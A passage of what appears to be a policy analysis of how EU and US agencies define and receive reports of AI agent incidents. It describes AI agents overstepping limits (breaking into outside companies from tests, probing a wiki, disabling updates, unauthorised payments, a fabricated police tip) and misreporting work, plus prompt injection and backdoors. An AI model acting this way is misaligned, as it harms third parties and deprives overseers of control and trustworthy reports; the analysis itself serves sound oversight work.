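ENISA receives regular anonymised summaries of NIS2 reports. It is not the first place to report an AI model's misbehaviour.

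None of these reports requires an attacker. Under NIS2, an organisation must report a significant incident whether or not it suspects a malicious act, though its early warning must say whether it does. Under the code, a developer reports if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even if somebody had hijacked the model. European organisations can therefore report before they know who directed an agent, while organisations in the US need to know that before they can call something a control incident.

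### The first enforcement test

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their agents' attacks before the attacks became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 1 September, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.

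That month, it also confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the wiki between 11 May and 2 July to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also probed the site for security flaws. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The Commission's spokesman wouldn't say when OpenAI's report had arrived.

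OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* points out that the law isn't entirely clear on how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. For example, the thousands of unwanted edits to the wiki are a nuisance for the people who run it, but they are hard to count as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property.

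In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office was demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) calls this an investigation. Hardwareluxx notes that the Office had only asked for information at that point and had not found a breach.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The agents were in internal tests, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. This fits the Act's purpose, since an agent inside another company's live systems is no longer confined to a laboratory. But legislators probably wrote the real-world exception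 for planned trials, and a court might not extend it to an accident.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which commits them to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. This gives the Commission's case only limited support, because the code is a way of complying with the Act. If the Act doesn't cover internal tests, the AI Office probably can't fine a company for breaking that commitment. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

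Timing also complicates enforcement. The attacks and the wiki activity took place before 2 August, although the duties on developers had applied for a year by then. For older models, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code's deadlines run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, so a five-day limit would have made little difference until then.

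### Events under both regimes, or neither

This division of labour is practical because the AI Office can demand that the developer provide the training and test results needed to find out why an uncompromised model misbehaved. A national cyber agency that mostly handles ransomware also doesn't have to develop the expertise to investigate such cases.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and disables a European water company's control systems. The water company would have to warn its national cyber authority within 24 hours. If the AI Act covers escaped tests, the developer would also have to send the AI Office a report on what its model did. As in the US, the reports on the damage and its cause could go to different offices. The national authorities that receive reports under the AI Act need not be the cyber agencies, so the cyber agency could spend weeks looking for a human intruder while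 another office had the developer's report.

Probably neither regime would require anyone to report the deleted logs. Losing them is an incident under NIS2, but the company may not be in a sector that the directive covers, and the loss may not be significant enough to report. The loss also falls below the code's thresholds, since nobody died and no infrastructure stopped, and the model's developer may never hear about it. The case stays out of the reports because the thresholds are too high and the people who could recognise a pattern don't know about it, not because the cause is uncertain. The same would be true if an outsider had planted the instruction in a support ticket.

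A pattern of deleted logs would matter because many customers may run copies of the same model. The code asks developers to monitor their models after release and keep track of near misses. Developers don't have to report each near miss separately, but they may have to revise the risk assessment they gave the AI Office if a near miss seriously undermines the case that the model is acceptable. Whether the Office learns of the pattern therefore depends a good deal on the developer's judgement.

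The Office also needs enough staff to follow up on the information it receives. In 2025, the chairs recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there was assigned to track frontier AI developments. A staff shortage would be serious because the cyber agencies have no general duty to investigate a model's behaviour if the Office does not.

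## The same harms under each document, and what falls within an agency's remit

A cyber agency's remit is the set of harms that it may or should study, set guidance for, receive reports on or act against. Published guidance influences what people expect of the agency, but only the law gives the agency power over anyone. Checking six harms first against the documents and then against US law shows that guidance and law can differ a good deal.

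### Six harms in nine documents

- **Leak:** an agent sends out private files after reading an instruction that an outsider planted in an email.
- **Backdoor:** a trigger phrase sets off a backdoor that a supplier built into the model.
- **Updates:** an agent disables a server's security updates to meet an uptime goal.
- **Break-in:** an agent under test breaks into an outside company, although nobody asked it to.
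- **Payment:** an agent with valid credentials makes a payment that nobody authorised.
- **False report:** an agent tells its operator that it finished work it had skipped, and no system or data suffers.

An attacker is behind the leak and the backdoor. In the other four cases, nobody has tampered with the model.

| Document | Leak | Backdoor | Updates | Break-in | Payment | False report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
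| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Covered | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| MITRE ATLAS | Covered | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| OWASP's agent lists | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| NIST's request, January 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Excluded |
| Five Eyes guidance, May 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
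| US definition of a control incident, October 2026 | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Covered | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| ETSI standard | Covered | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| EU code for large models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

A harm is "covered" if it falls within the document's subject, whether or not anyone has a duty to prevent it. "Excluded" includes harms that a document leaves out without mentioning them.

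It is unclear whether NIST's January request covers the payment, because the payment costs the company money without obviously harming its information. One could argue that the payment improperly changed the company's bank balance and so damaged the balance's integrity. The wording allows this argument, since a change can be improper even if the resulting record is accurate. But on that reading, almost any mistaken purchase would be a security breach.

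The October definition depends on the limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly. An operator that asked only for maximum uptime may never have said the updates must stay on. It could claim an implicit policy, since hardly anyone wants an unprotected server, but it would also have to show that changing one setting was "significant".

The false report is unclear for another reason. The definition includes controls that ensure human oversight, and an operator who supervises an agent mainly through its reports loses some oversight when they are false. A false claim that a person had approved a software release is probably significant, even if the release goes well, while one about a skipped formatting check hardly is.

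The break-in counts as a control incident because nobody asked for it, but in real tests it can be less clear what the model was asked to do. Parnes reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. If an operator tells a model that every target is simulated and the model then attacks a real company, the model has arguably done what it was asked. A false statement in the instructions is closer to a direction than a misconfigured network is, so the agencies' statements about human error may not settle this case.

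The Five Eyes agencies cover the false report because they warn about agents that misrepresent their actions, whether or not damage follows. Their general advice is just as broad. As quoted in a TinyFish newsletter, they tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency.

In Europe, a lawyer could contest the four exclusions under Article 15(5) because the paragraph mentions "model flaws". All the cells for the EU code are unclear because the code covers large-scale harm, and the six descriptions omit how much damage the agent did.

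### Who caused the harm, and what it damaged

Two filters explain most of the table. A document can ask who caused a harm, and it can ask which property the harm damaged.

NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS, Article 15(5) and the ETSI standard cover a harm only if an attacker causes it. NIST's January request dropped that requirement but covers only harms to confidentiality, integrity or availability. OWASP and the Five Eyes agencies don't apply either restriction strictly. The October definition excludes harms caused by attackers and uses the operator's limits in place of the three security properties.

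A catalogue of attacks excludes both the break-in and the false report, because both come from an uncompromised model. Filtering by the property harmed separates them, because only the break-in exposes anything, in this case an outside company's files. NIST's January request therefore covers the break-in but not the false report. A security team told that a document "covers misaligned models" still has to ask which harms by such models it covers.

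Something between these two harms has already happened. According to Parnes, Anthropic said that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The model didn't need to break into anything to send it. The tip could count as a control incident, because National Law Review lists unauthorised communications with external parties among the agencies' examples. Under a filter by property, it would count only if a false entry in police records is a loss of integrity.

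NIST has also tried a simpler division of AI incidents into two categories, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* at the agency's workshop in May. In a "cybersecurity incident", the AI is the "object", and an adversary compromises its security properties. In an "AI-induced incident", the AI is the "subject", and its misuse or malfunction causes harm. They listed specification gaming as a malfunction, alongside hallucinations and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users).

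This division combines the two filters in a single choice, and the disabled updates don't fit it well. The heading for cybersecurity incidents requires an adversary, but the working definition under it requires only that an occurrence jeopardise certain systems or their information without lawful authority. An agent that turned off a server's updates could arguably meet that definition, although its behaviour is on the list of malfunctions.

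The choice of category could affect who gets help. Raunak and Cihon planned separate work on each category, and suggested that the work on misuse and malfunction focus on harm to national security and public safety. An ordinary company whose agent disabled its updates might find that neither set of guidance was written for it. NIST has since published a plan for the work, but MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines.

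### The incident statute and the four harms without an attacker

Congress's definition of an incident applies to federal information security, so suppose that a federal agency runs the agents. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* (2020), an occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two tests:

| Harm | Does it jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority? | Does it violate, or imminently threaten to violate, a law, security rule or acceptable use policy? |
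|---|---|---|
| Updates | Arguable | Yes, if the agency has a rule on updates |
| Break-in | Yes | Yes, if it breaks the security rules of the test |
| Payment | Probably not | Only if it breaks a law or one of these rules |
| False report | No | Rarely |

Jeopardy has to be actual or imminent, so whether the disabled updates meet that test depends partly on whether intruders are already exploiting the missing fixes. It also depends on whether the agent's permission to change the settings amounts to lawful authority. The test of broken rules is much easier to apply. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which MeriTalk mentions in its report on attackers' use of agents, covers the prioritising of security updates. If the agent blocked an update that the directive required, the agency would have an incident without having to answer either question about jeopardy.

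The same test would help a federal agency that lost its logs the way the company with the maintenance agent did. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the federal baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. If an AI agent deleted last month's logs and there was no backup, the agency would breach that baseline.

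The break-in meets the jeopardy test because the statute refers to "information or an information system" without specifying whose. If the victim is a federal agency, it has a duty to report. This is a realistic possibility, since Parnes lists US State Department forms among the things laboratories' agents have affected.

The payment is harder to classify. The statute mentions a "violation of law" without limiting it to security law, so read literally, it covers a payment that broke the rules on public spending. It would also cover a late tax return, which nobody reports as a cyber incident. A court or an inspector would probably look for some connection to information security, which the payment may lack because an agency's spending limits are usually financial rules.

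The false report normally fails both tests. It might pass the second if the agent claimed to have carried out a required security check that it had skipped, because skipping the check would itself break a procedure. An agency could also require in its acceptable use policy that agents report their work truthfully. A false report would then be an incident even if it did no damage. Agencies can therefore partly decide what counts as an incident without waiting for Congress.

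### What three US agencies may require, receive or only advise

| Agency | May require | Receives | Advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Action by federal civilian agencies, through binding directives | Compulsory incident reports from those agencies, voluntary ones from others | Companies, local governments and critical infrastructure |
| NSA | Protection of the national security systems it controls | Voluntary reports of control incidents | AI laboratories and other organisations |
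| NIST | Nothing directly, although its standards can become binding on federal agencies | Voluntary reports of control incidents | Anyone who wants to use its guidance |

CISA can issue directives even when there is no attacker. The statute defines a binding operational directive as a compulsory direction to an agency to protect federal systems from a "known or reasonably suspected information security threat, vulnerability, or risk". An AI agent that tends to switch off updates is at least a risk. CISA could therefore order federal civilian agencies to stop their AI agents from controlling update settings, but it could only recommend this to a bank or a hospital.

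The logging rules are binding for federal agencies but only advisory for private companies. A memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the requirements for agencies. CISA's document, released in August, helps agencies comply, and CISA encourages critical infrastructure operators to use it as a benchmark. Help Net Security notes that private companies can also check their logging against its checklists.

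The NSA has authority over national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. A system can also qualify because it is critical to a military or intelligence mission, but the statute excludes routine payroll and finance software from this criterion. A payment made by an agent in an ordinary military payroll system may therefore fall outside the NSA's authority, even though the money belongs to the armed forces.

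NIST mainly writes standards. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, explain that these include minimum requirements for federal systems, and that the Secretary of Commerce can make them binding on federal agencies. The standards don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge approve. Organisations outside government may use them freely.

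### Mandatory reporting is still waiting

CISA's power to demand reports from the private sector depends on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026), and the rule's final provisions were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

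The definition that National Law Review quotes is narrower than the one for federal agencies. It requires an incident to "actually" jeopardise information or a system, so imminent danger isn't enough, and neither is breaking a security policy by itself. The incident must also be substantial, for instance because it seriously disrupts operations.

Under this definition, a hospital would report a serious break-in whether a criminal or a laboratory's agent was behind it. It probably wouldn't report the disabled updates until somebody exploited them, and the payment and the false report would almost never qualify. It is less certain whether the laboratory would have to report. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors the rule covers, but the duty falls on a company that experiences an incident, and the laboratory could say that only the hospital did.

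The rule would also give CISA stronger means of investigating. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine says CISA will be able to issue administrative subpoenas and enforce them through the courts. The proposed version would require organisations to keep records related to a reported incident for two years. These records could help establish whether anyone had directed an agent, though the laboratory would hold many of the useful ones.

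Some companies already have to report to other parts of the government. Cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies must make disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. A Senate bill would also require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report "security incidents" within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reports. The bill's effect on models that have not been compromised would depend heavily on how Congress defines that term.

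### What a taxonomy can do without legal force

The documents that cover most of the harms in the table have the least legal force. OWASP is a volunteer project, and the Five Eyes guidance is advisory. Article 15(5) will bind providers of high-risk systems, but it covers only the two harms that involve an attacker. The EU code is a partial exception, because it lists a model's own tendencies as a source of risk and a regulator accepts it as evidence of compliance.

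A voluntary taxonomy still affects what organisations look for, test and pay for, and can influence what a government learns. On 9 November, CISA released a new reporting form that uses the terms of MITRE's ATT&CK framework in its questions about observed activity. According to MeriTalk, this lets CISA compare reports and spot connections between incidents.

ATT&CK describes what adversaries do. The form also asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An organisation whose own agent disabled its updates could choose "insider threat", although CISA's definition of an insider refers to a person. If some organisations choose that answer and others leave it blank, CISA will have trouble counting these cases and may not be able to find them among the reports it has the legal power to receive.

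Omitting a risk from a taxonomy doesn't reduce an agency's power either, so CISA could issue a directive about a risk that ATLAS doesn't list. A taxonomy or definition can become binding if somebody with authority adopts it. For example, if a contract incorporates the procurement version of the statute's definition, *3004.470-2 Definitions*, the supplier is contractually required to follow it.

### The case for a wide remit

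The main argument for including uncompromised models in a security agency's remit is that a victim sees the loss before learning the cause. In Parnes's examples, the fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. If an agency accepted only reports of attacks, a victim could wait months to find out whether its case qualified.

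Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the action reached an outside party. He puts the true number of cases above 80, but this is his own tally, and he sells security services.

Logs may not show the cause either. TechInformed notes that when an agent acts as a "confused deputy" for somebody with fewer privileges, the action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs may look legitimate. They would look much the same if the agent had acted on its own. ExecutiveGov adds that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss both prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions.

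Bills can be just as ambiguous. In October, the coding service OpenCode told some users that it had exposed their access keys for AI providers. Lebanon24 reports that users found unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 from a single night. The leak probably explains those charges, but a customer who saw only the bill couldn't have told whether a thief had used the key or an agent had run all night on a badly defined task.

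A second argument, made in *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST's January request, is that organisations must trust an agent's judgement as well as its execution, because the agent selects its own actions. If a system's safety depends on that judgement, advice from an agency that ignores bad judgement will be incomplete. This is a good reason to include uncompromised models in guidance, but a weaker reason to give an agency enforcement powers over them, since it can advise on permissions and backups without such powers.

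Equal losses from two causes also don't show that one agency should handle both. A shopkeeper can lose the same stock to a fire or a burglary, but firefighters respond to one and police to the other, even though many countries use one emergency number for both. Uncertainty about causes similarly supports a shared place to report and shared advice on the first few hours, but not a single agency for everything that follows.

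### The case for a narrow remit

Critics of a wide remit can point out that an agency that is good at tracing intruders may be poor at judging why a model chose a harmful shortcut, and that each case it takes on uses staff who could be helping ransomware victims. CISA is already responding to numerous attacks that use agents, and it has acknowledged comments on its CIRCIA proposal that ask for lighter reporting burdens and clearer definitions.

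The worry is greatest if the remit has no filter. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into intentional and unintentional ones. The unintentional ones include discrimination, opaqueness and user error as well as unauthorised decisions. A cyber agency that accepted every AI failure that involved no attacker would soon be handling complaints about biased hiring software, which other regulators understand much better.

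Another objection is that developers are responsible for correcting their models. A cyber agency can tell a company to restrict its agent's permissions, but it can't retrain the model, and customers may come to rely on warnings when they should be demanding a better product. This is a strong objection to making the agency responsible for correcting models, but not to having it collect reports, which could show a developer that the same thing had happened to 50 of its customers.

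The last objection is that people will redescribe harms to fit an agency's remit. If an agency can act only on threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability, its officials have a reason to call the unauthorised payment a loss of integrity. Investigators might then check whether somebody had altered the accounts, when the company needed a spending limit and a person to approve large payments. Officials could also call the false report a loss of integrity, because the statute's definition of integrity includes "authenticity". But a message is authentic if it came from its apparent sender, so a false report that the agent sent is still authentic.

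These objections mostly concern harms that leave information and systems intact. They have little force against the break-in, which any cyber agency would recognise as its business if a person had done it, or against the disabled updates, since keeping servers up to date is standard security advice.

The security property harmed is therefore a better boundary for a security agency's remit than the cause. A hospital can usually say on the first day whether somebody has copied its files or stopped its systems, but it may need months to find out who or what directed the intruder. An agency that filters reports by the property harmed can accept the hospital's report immediately and pass the question of cause to people who can examine the model. The cause does matter for the October definition, which is meant to identify which of their own failures laboratories should study.

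A boundary based on property would leave out most unauthorised payments. Banks, auditors and the police already deal with those, and they can investigate a payment without calling it a data breach.

The false report is the more awkward omission, because there may be no victim to complain and no other agency clearly responsible for it. Suppose an agent says that it has tested the backups when it hasn't. Nothing is wrong with the data yet, so a cyber agency that filters cases by property has no reason to take this one. A laboratory could voluntarily report it to CAISSI and the NSA if it considered the false statement a significant breach of human oversight, or a near-miss. An ordinary company would probably tell its supplier, but it might not notice the problem until it needed the backups.
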